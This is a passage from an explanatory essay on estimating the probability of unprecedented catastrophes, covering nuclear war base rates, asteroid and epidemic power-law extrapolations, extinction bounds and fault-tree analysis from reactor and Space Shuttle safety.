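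All these figures assume that *p* is the same every year and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. But Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimates in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. He still uses a constant rate, because nobody can say when the next such month will come. This is a fair reason to use a long-run average if crises remain about as frequent and leaders handle them about as well, but it would not justify an estimate of 1.2% a year in the middle of a crisis.

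### Where the record starts

The 81-year count starts just after the only nuclear attacks in history, which makes the starting point suspect. Counting those attacks as one event in 82 years gives much higher estimates.

| Record used | Years | Attacks | Next year (Laplace / Jeffreys) | Next 100 years (Laplace / Jeffreys) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After August 1945 | 81 | 0 | 1.2% / 0.6% | 55% / 33% |
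| Including August 1945 | 82 | 1 | 2.4% / 1.8% | 80% / 70% |
| From 1955 | 71 | 0 | 1.4% / 0.7% | 58% / 35% |
| From 1992 to 2025 | 34 | 0 | 2.8% / 1.4% | 74% / 49% |

Analysts have good reasons to leave 1945 out of the record. The United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) adds that Japan didn't know the weapons existed, so the threat of them could not have coerced it into surrendering. But an analyst who drops 1945 because conditions have changed should also ask whether they changed again in later years. Hellman starts in 1955, when he thinks the era of nuclear deterrence began. Someone who thinks the end of the Cold War fundamentally changed the risk might start in 1992.

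An analyst who starts the record after the Cold War, because that period was more dangerous than the present, ends up with a higher estimate of the risk, since she has removed 46 years without a nuclear war. To avoid this, she would have to include some of the Cold War record in her prior and decide how much weight to give it.

### Counting near misses

Hellman thinks the record contains more information than the number of years without a nuclear war. He compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. By 2021 he had counted 66 tails in a row since 1955, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge before falling, and an analyst who records only "tails" loses that information. Engineers could have used similar evidence about the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Its tyres had been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower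 airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that month, a burst tyre ruptured a tank and the fuel caught fire.

Hellman applied this idea to nuclear war in a 2008 paper, which he later explained to students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). He considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba and divided the path to such a war into four steps.

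| Step | Estimate | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Counted: three events in 50 years |
| It becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | Counted: one of the three |
| Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in the crisis | 10% to 50% | Judged |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | Judged |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an annual probability between 0.02% and 0.5%. Hellman called this a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a nuclear war could start.

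The counted steps contribute less than they seem to. Multiplying three potential triggers in 50 years by the one-in-three fraction that became crises gives one crisis in 50 years, so the number of triggers cancels out. Hellman recommends in his later chapter estimating the rate of crises directly. The whole spread of the result, a factor of 25, comes from the two steps estimated by judgment.

Hellman based his estimate of the chance that a crisis turns nuclear on what people in the White House said about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Hellman discounted Bundy's and Dillon's views because they hadn't known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet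 troops on the island had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. That is a good reason to think Bundy's figure was too low, but it doesn't show that the right figure was at least 10%, the bottom of Hellman's range. If Hellman had used Bundy's 1% there, the lower end of his final estimate would have been 0.002% a year instead of 0.02%.

In his later chapter, he estimates the risk at around 1% a year. He argues that 10% is too high because the chance of 66 years without a nuclear war would then be about one in a thousand. He also thinks 0.1% is too low. At one major crisis every 66 years, there would be about fifteen in a thousand years, and he finds it likely that at least one would end in nuclear war. This argument depends on how likely each crisis is to turn nuclear. If the chance is 10%, the probability that at least one of the fifteen does is 79%, but with Bundy's 1% it is only 14%.

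### False alarms

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) looked at a different path, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles in response. It used a fault tree, an engineering diagram that shows how combinations of failures could cause an accident.

In this account of the American system, officers hold a conference when one type of sensor signals a possible launch. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a more serious conference to assess the threat. They bring in the president only if they are highly confident that the attack is real, and the president may then have anywhere from half an hour to almost no time to decide. The counts used as inputs come from 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 of the lowest-level conferences a year and either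 none or two at the next level.

Other inputs involved more judgment. Barrett and colleagues took the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis from Hellman, with 2% as the most likely value and 6% as the maximum. They also used a survey of experts on nuclear terrorism and analysts' estimates of how long leaders would have to decide. For the chance that a leader would launch on a convincing false alarm, they used a uniform prior, the assumption behind Laplace's rule. They knew of only one false alarm that had led a leader to consider launching, in 1995, when Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket. With one case and no launch, Laplace's rule gives a one in three chance of a launch next time. Almost all of this estimate comes from the prior, and Barrett and colleagues say the weaknesses of their method may be most obvious at this step.

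Barrett and colleagues' June 2013 preprint, which differs considerably from the published version, gives a median probability of 0.9% a year for inadvertent nuclear war, with a mean of 2% and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. As a check, they calculated the zero-event upper bound for the 37 years in which they assumed the warning systems had worked in roughly the same way. It came to 8% a year, well above their mean. But the test is weak, because an estimate a thousand times lower would also have passed.

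Near misses are hard to interpret. A false alarm that officers correctly dismiss might have started a war, but it is also evidence that the checks work. When Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer serious false alarms, there were fewer dismissed alarms as evidence for the checks, so their model gave each remaining alarm a higher chance of reaching the president.

Luisa Rodriguez, writing for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019), noticed the same ambiguity. Many accounts of close calls end with officers finding no other sign of an attack and concluding that a machine has malfunctioned. This could mean that the world has been lucky many times, or that it is hard for a false alarm to start a war. She leaned slightly towards the second reading but called the evidence very weak.

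### The same incidents, with and without a number

Estimating the probability of nuclear war from near misses requires judging how close each one came. In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, and described 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin. They assigned no probability to any scenario or to nuclear war as a whole, because that would have required considerable guesswork. Some historians think several of the incidents nearly ended in nuclear war, while others think none since 1945 came close.

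One of the 60 incidents took place on a Soviet submarine that American destroyers were trying to force to the surface during the Cuban crisis. By some accounts, its commander, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped him. By other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm him down, but Savitsky never came close to firing. Hellman, relying on the more alarming accounts, suggests there was around a 25% chance that the crew would have used the torpedo, reasoning that one of the two officers wanted to. Baum and colleagues use the incident to show how ambiguous the evidence is, and don't assign it a probability.

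The statistician Spencer Graves favours listing incidents and estimating how likely each would be to cause a war if it happened again. He says that refusing to speculate in this way amounts in practice to treating the probability as negligible. That is true of some people who refuse, but not of Baum and colleagues, who want policymakers to look for the measures that would reduce the risk most. Policymakers can act to reduce the risk without first estimating the probability of war.

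Rodriguez put the probability of a nuclear war anywhere at 1.1% a year. She averaged the historical rate of about 1.4%, from one wartime use of nuclear weapons in 74 years, with estimates from expert surveys and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions). For a nuclear war between the United States and Russia she got 0.38% a year, the arithmetic mean of 0.9% from Barrett and colleagues' model, 0.24% from a survey of security experts and 0.01% inferred from superforecasters. The highest of these is ninety times the lowest and accounts for most of the mean. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers' product, would have been 0.13%. Rodriguez warned that her figures looked more precise than they were.

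Others then used her figure as a starting point. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety appears to have adjusted it downwards, citing lessons learned from close calls. Scoblic and Rosenberg (2022) criticised that forecast in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. J. Peter Scoblic, a specialist in nuclear policy, raised the figure to 0.65% because most US–Russian arms control agreements had collapsed. When the forecasters replied that Rodriguez should have used a geometric mean, Scoblic and Rosenberg accepted that this would lower Scoblic's estimate slightly. Scoblic's figure can be traced back through Rodriguez's average and Barrett and colleagues' model to Hellman's count of Cuban crises. Because these four estimates share much of the same evidence, they support each other less than they appear to.

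### From one weapon to a global catastrophe

The figures from the 81 years without nuclear use estimate the chance that at least one nuclear weapon will be used in war. Full-scale nuclear war has never occurred, and no one has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could retaliate with its own, so there are no cases from which to calculate how often a first use escalates. Any estimate of how likely one use is to lead to global catastrophe therefore rests on judgment. Multiplying Laplace's 1.2% by Hellman's range of 10% to 50% for escalation gives a probability of full-scale war between 0.12% and 0.6% a year, but no historical cases of escalation support either end of that range.

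The chance that a nuclear war starts is easily confused with the chance that it becomes full-scale. In his later chapter, Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for simplicity, though he acknowledges that a nuclear war could stay limited. Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of a mistaken launch, but not how many missiles would follow it.

Samotsvety and Scoblic disagreed about escalation. Samotsvety estimated that if Russia and NATO fought a nuclear exchange that killed at least one person, the chance of a nuclear weapon hitting London would be 18%. Scoblic said 65%, though he thought 50% would also be reasonable given how little data there is. Strategists have argued about whether a nuclear war would escalate since the beginning of the Cold War. Both sides would have strong reasons to stop, but each would also have a reason to strike before losing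 its weapons. Scoblic quoted General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, who said after a 2018 exercise that it ends in global nuclear war every time. This is some evidence that escalation is hard to control, but officers in an exercise are rehearsing the use of nuclear forces and know that nobody will die.

The principle of indifference, which gives each outcome equal probability, doesn't help either, because the result again depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. Scoblic and Rosenberg pointed out in a reply to a commenter that an analyst could make full-scale war look unlikely just by listing many kinds of limited war separately.

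The consequences of a full-scale war are also uncertain. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists fires and nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) among the effects that scientists need to understand better. Anyone estimating the chance that nuclear war kills billions of people has to make a judgment about these effects as well as the chance of war.

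### What the numbers are good for

The Department of Defense had asked the National Academies to examine methods for assessing the risk of nuclear war. The committee concluded that past cases are too rare to provide much direct evidence for estimating the probability of such a war. For some parts of the problem, it said, analysts often have only expert opinion, and they should tell decision makers where the opinions came from, what biases the experts may have and how the assumptions affect the results. The committee said analysts can still use risk analysis on narrower problems, and that comparing the risk under different policies may be more useful to a decision maker than an absolute figure.

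Barrett and colleagues' model shows both the appeal and the limits of that advice. They estimated that if both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. An official doesn't have to trust either figure to conclude that the measure is worth considering. But the size of the improvement also depends on the model's assumptions. If leaders ignore alarms outside a crisis, moving the submarines cuts the risk to a tenth of its original level instead of a third.

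Scoblic thought nuclear war was "pretty close to a definitional example" of Knight's uncertainty, at least if Knight meant the absence of statistics from past experience. He added that the history is too limited to validate any particular model of the risk. He still gave a forecast, putting the chance of a conventional war between Russia and NATO within a year at 5% and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear at 25%, for a combined probability of 1.25%. He argued that splitting the question this way moves it closer to risk in Knight's sense, because Russia and NATO have a long history of confronting each other without fighting. That history helps with the 5% estimate, but the 25% came from his own judgment and an informal canvass of experts, whose answers varied widely.

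James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy program, once thought that forecasting nuclear war was not worth attempting. In a 2023 essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, he compared it to forecasting today's US presidential elections using only the results of the four held before the country overhauled its electoral system in 1804. The war in Ukraine persuaded him that such forecasts were valuable, though he still considered them difficult. American officials deciding how much to help Ukraine were already acting on assumptions about whether Russia would use a nuclear weapon, and he thought it better for them to state and debate those assumptions.

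He also thought that officials needed a rough estimate of the absolute risk as well as a comparison of policies. An official could reasonably support sending equipment for an attempt to retake Crimea if the attempt carried a 0.01% chance of a Russian nuclear attack, but she would be much less likely to support it if the chance were 10%.

Early in the war in Ukraine, Acton thought the main danger was direct intervention by NATO, and later he thought it was a Ukrainian campaign to retake Crimea. Because the most likely route to nuclear war had changed within a year, he doubted the value of estimating the probability of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over the next 50 years.

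## Extrapolating from smaller events: pandemics and asteroids

Unlike analysts of nuclear war, who have at most one case to count, analysts of asteroids and epidemics have long lists of smaller events. To estimate the chance of an event larger than any on the list, they work out how often events of each size have happened, fit a curve, and extend it to the size they are worried about.

The curve is often a power law, in which the share of events larger than some size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α. The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get bigger. Events ten times as large are ten times as rare if α is 1, but only about three times as rare if α is 0.5. Extending the curve makes sense only if the same process produces both the small and the large events, and works the same way at larger sizes.

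### Asteroids

Asteroids come closest to meeting that condition, because the same laws of motion apply to rocks of every size and astronomers can count asteroids without waiting for impacts. Nobody in recorded history has seen an asteroid more than 140 metres wide strike the Earth, but *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often it happens. The study simulated five million asteroids with orbits like those of known ones, and used a NASA service to follow each for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is four chances in a billion per asteroid per year. Astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size by mid-2023, probably about 46% of the total, so there should be about 22,800. Multiplying that total by the chance per asteroid gives roughly one impact every 11,000 years.

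Three hits is a small number. Nugent and colleagues also tried two and four, which gave about one in 17,000 and one in 8,000 a year. A standard 95% interval for a count of three would be wider, from about one in 53,000 to one in 3,700. But other methods give similar results. Of the eight estimates Nugent and colleagues list, published between 1941 and 2025, five lie between one in 25,000 and one in 10,000 a year. The risk over the next century is lower than the long-run average, because none of the asteroids already found has a meaningful chance of hitting.

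Even for asteroids, small events are sometimes a poor guide to larger ones. *Small Near-Earth Asteroids as a Source of Meteorites* (2015) reported that above ten metres, telescope counts agreed fairly well with a power law extended from fireballs, the bright trails of small asteroids burning up in the atmosphere. Later work found a large gap between the telescope and fireball estimates at around ten metres, which *Decameter-sized Earth impactors* (2025) confirmed. *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026) puts the gap at about a factor of ten and describes the reasons for it as unresolved. This is a manageable problem for astronomers because they count the large asteroids directly, but someone who had only the fireball data would not know there was a discrepancy.

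Estimating how many people asteroids will kill also takes more than knowing how often they hit. A 150-metre asteroid that lands in a remote ocean might kill nobody, and models of how a much larger one would affect the climate are hard to check against evidence. The blogger titotal adds in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that we can estimate the chance of a dinosaur-killing asteroid heading for Earth, but have no reliable data on whether people would manage to deflect it.

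### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemics have a much messier record. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and new treatments changed how epidemics end, and they left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV. They had a duration and a death toll for 182 epidemics. For another 108, they knew only that fewer than 10,000 people had died, and for the remaining 105 they had dates but no death toll.

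An epidemic's intensity is the number of deaths it causes per year as a share of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed 5.7 people per thousand per year. The measured intensities closely followed a generalized Pareto distribution, a curve that turns into a power law for large events, with an exponent of 0.71. An epidemic ten times as intense is therefore only about five times as rare. On this curve, roughly 0.35% of all epidemics are at least as intense as the 1918 influenza.

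Marani and colleagues also needed the number of epidemics per year to calculate an annual probability, and that number has varied ninefold since 1600. The chance of an epidemic as intense as 1918's has therefore varied between 0.27% and 1.9% a year. It was about one in 91 around 1918. At the rate of outbreaks from 2000 to 2019, it was about one in 400, with a 95% interval from one in 489 to one in 332. That interval looks too narrow, because it covers errors in the old death tolls but not the possibility that they fitted the wrong kind of curve. They obtained it by randomly changing each historical figure by up to 50% and repeating the calculation.

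The method looks most convincing for events of a size that people have already seen. For an epidemic as intense as COVID-19, the same curve gives an annual chance of about 1.7%. For most purposes, that is close enough to the 2% to 3% estimated for a COVID-sized death toll in a Center for Global Development working paper (2023), which simulated outbreaks instead of fitting a curve to past ones.

### How fat is the tail?

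Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, looked at total deaths instead of intensity. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least a thousand people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. A few enormous epidemics pull up the mean, and the Black Death alone accounts for almost 40% of all the deaths on the list.

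Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent of about 0.62. When the exponent is below 1, the curve has no finite average, because as epidemics get larger, their death tolls grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Real death tolls can't exceed the world's population, so they rescaled the data to move that limit to infinity, fitted the curve, and then converted back. This raised the average death toll from 4.9 million to 7 million, because the new figure allows for disasters that the curve implies but the record doesn't contain.

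Statisticians call such a distribution fat-tailed, the tail being the rare, extreme events at its far end. Past averages are unreliable when tails are fat. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* (2025) criticizes one widely cited estimate of annual deaths from outbreaks for including the 1918 pandemic, which makes it almost ten times higher. The criticism is fair, but leaving 1918 out would be no better, because rare events cause most of the deaths.

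Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average and a tail that eventually thins out faster than any power law's, fits them equally well. A power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The power law's exponent also depended on where he started the fit. It was 0.344 when he counted only epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, and larger when he started higher.

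The choice of curve has little effect on estimates near the data but a very large effect on estimates far from them. The table assumes that epidemics killing at least a million people start about once every 20 years, roughly the rate in Cirillo and Taleb's list since the influenza of 1889, and extends that rate to larger death tolls. The exponents 0.47 and 0.91 are one standard error below and above their estimate, so their data don't rule out either.

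| Curve beyond one million deaths | At least 10 million deaths, per year | At least 1 billion deaths, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 0.344 (Corral) | 1 in 44 | 1 in 220 |
| Power law, α = 0.47 | 1 in 59 | 1 in 510 |
| Power law, α = 0.62 (Cirillo and Taleb) | 1 in 83 | 1 in 1,400 |
| Power law, α = 0.91 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Log-normal (Corral) | 1 in 61 | 1 in 1,700 |

Raising the exponent from 0.47 to 0.91 changes the chance of ten million deaths by a factor of less than three, but the chance of a billion deaths by a factor of about twenty. Each further tenfold increase in deaths multiplies the gap by another 2.75. Including Corral's lower exponent widens the range for a billion deaths to a factor of fifty. No epidemic on the list has killed a billion people, so nobody can use the list to check which row is right.

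(The 0.71 from Marani and colleagues is not another estimate of the same exponent. A slow epidemic can kill a great many people at low intensity, as HIV has.)

### What the old epidemics leave out

All of these curves rest on the assumption that the past is representative of the future. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, argues that the risk of very large natural pandemics is more uncertain than the historical record indicates. Earlier analysts had reasoned that such pandemics must be rare because hardly any have occurred. In his view, they overlooked selection biases in the historical data and changes in the underlying risk over time.

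The studies above have both problems. Chroniclers recorded some places and centuries far better than others, and a list ranked by deaths doesn't show how lethal a disease was to the people it reached. Cirillo and Taleb list the New England epidemic of 1616 to 1620 at 7,000 deaths, which makes it one of their smaller events. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017), the Massachusett, who lived in that region, lost 86% of their population after contact with European diseases, and the Western Abenaki lost 98%.

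The risk of a pandemic also changes over time. Air travel raises it by spreading diseases that would once have died out in one valley, while better medicine lowers it. Marani and colleagues allow the number of outbreaks to change over time but keep the shape of the curve fixed. They calculate that if new diseases emerged three times as often, an epidemic like 1918's would occur about every 127 years instead of every 400. But they fitted the shape to epidemics from before 1945, when doctors could do much less about them, so the curve may not describe how severe the next one will be.

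### Engineered pathogens

The historical record includes natural pandemics as severe as the Black Death and small biological attacks, but no engineered pathogen that spread around the world. Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that they have no historical data for a biological catastrophe on that scale. They estimated the risk of human extinction in several ways to see how much the answers would differ.

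| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction per century | What they had to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk | 1 in 50 (by 2100) | That the participants' median guess is informative |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 10,000 resulting pandemics leads to extinction |
| Power law for terrorism | 1 in 7,000 | 10% of attacks that kill over 5 billion lead to extinction |
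| Power law for war | 1 in 20,000 | Bioweapons cause 10% of wars that kill over 5 billion, and 10% of those lead to extinction |

The highest of these figures is more than 12,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that the numbers are rough guesses and that the 1 in 10,000 figure is somewhat arbitrary.

The terrorism estimate shows how much can go wrong in a short calculation. It used an exponent of about 0.5, taken from earlier research on chemical and biological attacks. With that exponent, the share of attacks killing more than five billion people is (5 billion)^−0.5, or about 1 in 70,000. The estimate also assumed one attack a year, based on how often such incidents had occurred. But the formula applies to attacks that kill at least one person, and most of those incidents killed nobody. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents cited, only the anthrax letters of 2001 caused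 any deaths. Counting only fatal attacks would make the estimate about forty times lower. On the other hand, using the war estimate's exponent of 0.41 would make the original figure about seven times higher.

The main difficulty, which these corrections don't address, is that past attackers had crude weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that models based on historical data miss the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced bioweapons much easier to build. A curve fitted to the anthrax letters can't account for a virus that someone designs in 2035. People who try to allow for such technology end up relying on judgment rather than counts of past epidemics. Toby Ord, for instance, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 0.01% from a natural pandemic and 3% from an engineered one, which is 300 times as high, as *Four New Horsemen of an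 Apocalypse?* reports.

### The bound from human survival

The one piece of evidence about human extinction itself is that it hasn't happened. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it much like the zero-event bound on nuclear attacks, but with a record of 200,000 years instead of 81. If natural causes had a constant one in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they regard a rate that high as almost impossible. At one in 87,000, the chance of lasting this long is one in ten, and they think the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago changes the second figure to one in 870,000.

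These bounds cover every natural cause at once, including ones that nobody has thought of. They also provide a check on the epidemic curves. If the curve from Marani and colleagues is extended further than they take it, it implies that at the recent pace of outbreaks, an epidemic killing people fast enough to wipe out the world's population in a year would begin about once every 16,000 years. If every such epidemic had killed everyone, the chance of humanity surviving for 200,000 years would have been about four in a million. So either the curve bends downwards somewhere, or epidemics of that kind end before they kill everyone, or they were much rarer when people lived in small scattered groups.

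The obvious objection is that only surviving species can examine their own history. If science takes a species a very long time to develop, then any species that can date its own fossils will find that it has survived for a long time, however dangerous its past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that this is true only if science could not have come early. Suppose natural disasters typically wiped out a species within a thousand years, and science arrived by chance, on average after a million years. Nearly all such species would die out before developing science. The few that did develop it would mostly do so within their first thousand years or so, and would therefore have a short history. A long history is thus still evidence of a low extinction rate. When they modelled science as arriving in a single chance step, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two, however long science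 took on average.

The reply fails if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, say 195,000 years, because then no one develops it early. They consider this implausible, citing art and advanced tools in Africa 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This shows that the timing was flexible, but not that anyone could have been dating fossils 150,000 years ago, so I would not put much weight on it alone.

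Other species are a better check because their fates had little to do with whether humans would ever study them. Fossils suggest that a typical mammal species has at most about a one in 560,000 chance of going extinct each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both are well within the bounds.

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or diminished over human history. Humans survived for 200,000 years without nuclear weapons, virus laboratories or AI systems, so that record is no evidence of whether we can survive them. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate the difference with President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war. If 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, a percentage they chose for the example, the extinction risk in 1962 would have been more than four times their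 most cautious bound.

The bounds still help with natural dangers that modern life makes worse. If natural disease now has a one in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, and perhaps 870 times.

### A curve for AI deaths

titotal tried the method on terrorism, where the data are unusually good. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls followed a power law. Extending it to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this seriously. The trend holds over three orders of magnitude and the extension covers another seven, so a slight downward bend would make the answer a thousand times lower or more. The exponent had also changed a lot during those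 50 years, from 1.5 to 3. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's terrorism estimate comes to about 1 in 14,000 over the same length of time, more than 20,000 times as high, partly because they used a much flatter curve for chemical and biological attacks.

Doing the same for AI would be harder. AI systems have caused far fewer deaths than terrorists have, too few to establish a trend, and titotal expects that a curve fitted to those deaths would give a very low probability of extinction. But the curve would only reflect the systems that caused them, not how capable future systems will be or how society will respond. Even the break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't change the curve, because nobody died.

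Epidemiologists face a milder version of this problem. Marani and colleagues discarded every epidemic after 1945 because medicine had changed the process they were studying, which still left them 395. An analyst who discarded AI deaths whenever the technology changed that much would have almost no data left to fit a curve to. A very low figure from such a curve would therefore be no reason to dismiss Hubinger's 10% estimate, though the curve's unreliability wouldn't support that estimate either.

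## Building a probability from a chain of causes

Engineers who design reactors and rockets often need the probability of an accident that has never happened. They divide the accident into steps and combine the probabilities of the steps, rather than extending a curve from smaller accidents. Hellman did the same for a war over Cuba. This works best when the steps happen often enough to count, as when valves stick in a reactor that has never melted down.

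### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree, like the one Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms, starts with the accident and works backwards. The analyst writes a failure at the top, such as "emergency cooling fails", and asks what could cause it. She asks the same about each cause until she reaches parts whose failure rates she knows. If all the causes must occur together to produce the failure, she joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, she joins them with an OR gate and, when the probabilities are small, adds them. For example, if the cooling system has two pumps and needs only one, and each pump fails on one occasion in 100, both fail on one occasion in 10,000.

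An event tree starts with a fault and works forwards. A pipe bursts, and the tree branches according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the cooling then fails one time in 10,000, the reactor overheats by this route about once in 10 million years. (These figures are invented.)

Multiplying the failure rates of two pumps assumes that they fail independently. If each pump fails on one occasion in 100, and one failure in ten comes from a flood or something else that disables both, they fail together on about one occasion in 1,000, about ten times as often as if they failed independently. In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around the electrical cables. The fire disabled emergency cooling systems that were supposed to back each other up, and the operators had to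 improvise with other pumps.

### Two estimates and their records

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study as the first large-scale use of both event trees and fault trees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975, when no large commercial reactor of the kind it covered had ever melted down. The study team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

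In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis said it couldn't tell whether this figure was too high or too low, but was certain the study had understated the uncertainty. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later, part of a reactor's core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

American power reactors had by then run for roughly 500 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's figure was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2.5%. But by the end of 2025 they had run for about 5,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, and his figure implies a 22% chance of at least one over that longer period. One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any rate from about one per 900 reactor-years to one per 200,000, so the American record doesn't refute the estimate.

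The worldwide record is less favourable. In about 20,000 reactor-years, five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. At Rasmussen's rate, one would be expected, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%. However, a single tsunami cut the power to all three reactors at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more is 8%. Chernobyl's reactor was also a Soviet design that the study had not covered. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, perhaps by a factor of three to five, but it was not absurd. The study had also identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major dangers, and both occurred at Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling.

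The Space Shuttle is a clearer case, because two groups at NASA gave very different figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts what the physicist Richard Feynman found when he helped investigate the 1986 loss of *Challenger*. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while the engineers he surveyed expected about one in 100.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two Shuttles with their crews. If the risk had been one in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of one in 100, it would have been 39%. Feynman spoke to the engineers after *Challenger* exploded on the 25th flight, so hindsight may have influenced their estimate. But NASA lost one Shuttle in the next 110 flights, almost exactly what the estimate implied.

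Feynman also reported a range safety officer's count of 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket launches, or about one in 24. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew. Feynman thought that with special care NASA might get the rate slightly below one in 100, but probably not to one in 1,000. The better estimate was therefore close to an adjusted base rate, and the managers would have needed strong evidence to justify a figure a thousand times lower.

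### The chance that the argument is wrong

Losing two Shuttles was not a one-in-a-million stroke of bad luck for NASA's managers, because the reasoning behind their figure was wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone who reads a very low risk estimate should allow for this possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument for the estimate is sound. A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The probability that the reader wants is

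P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes slightly less than one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes one in 1,000 times one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

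| Report's figure | Chance of a flaw | Risk if there is a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |

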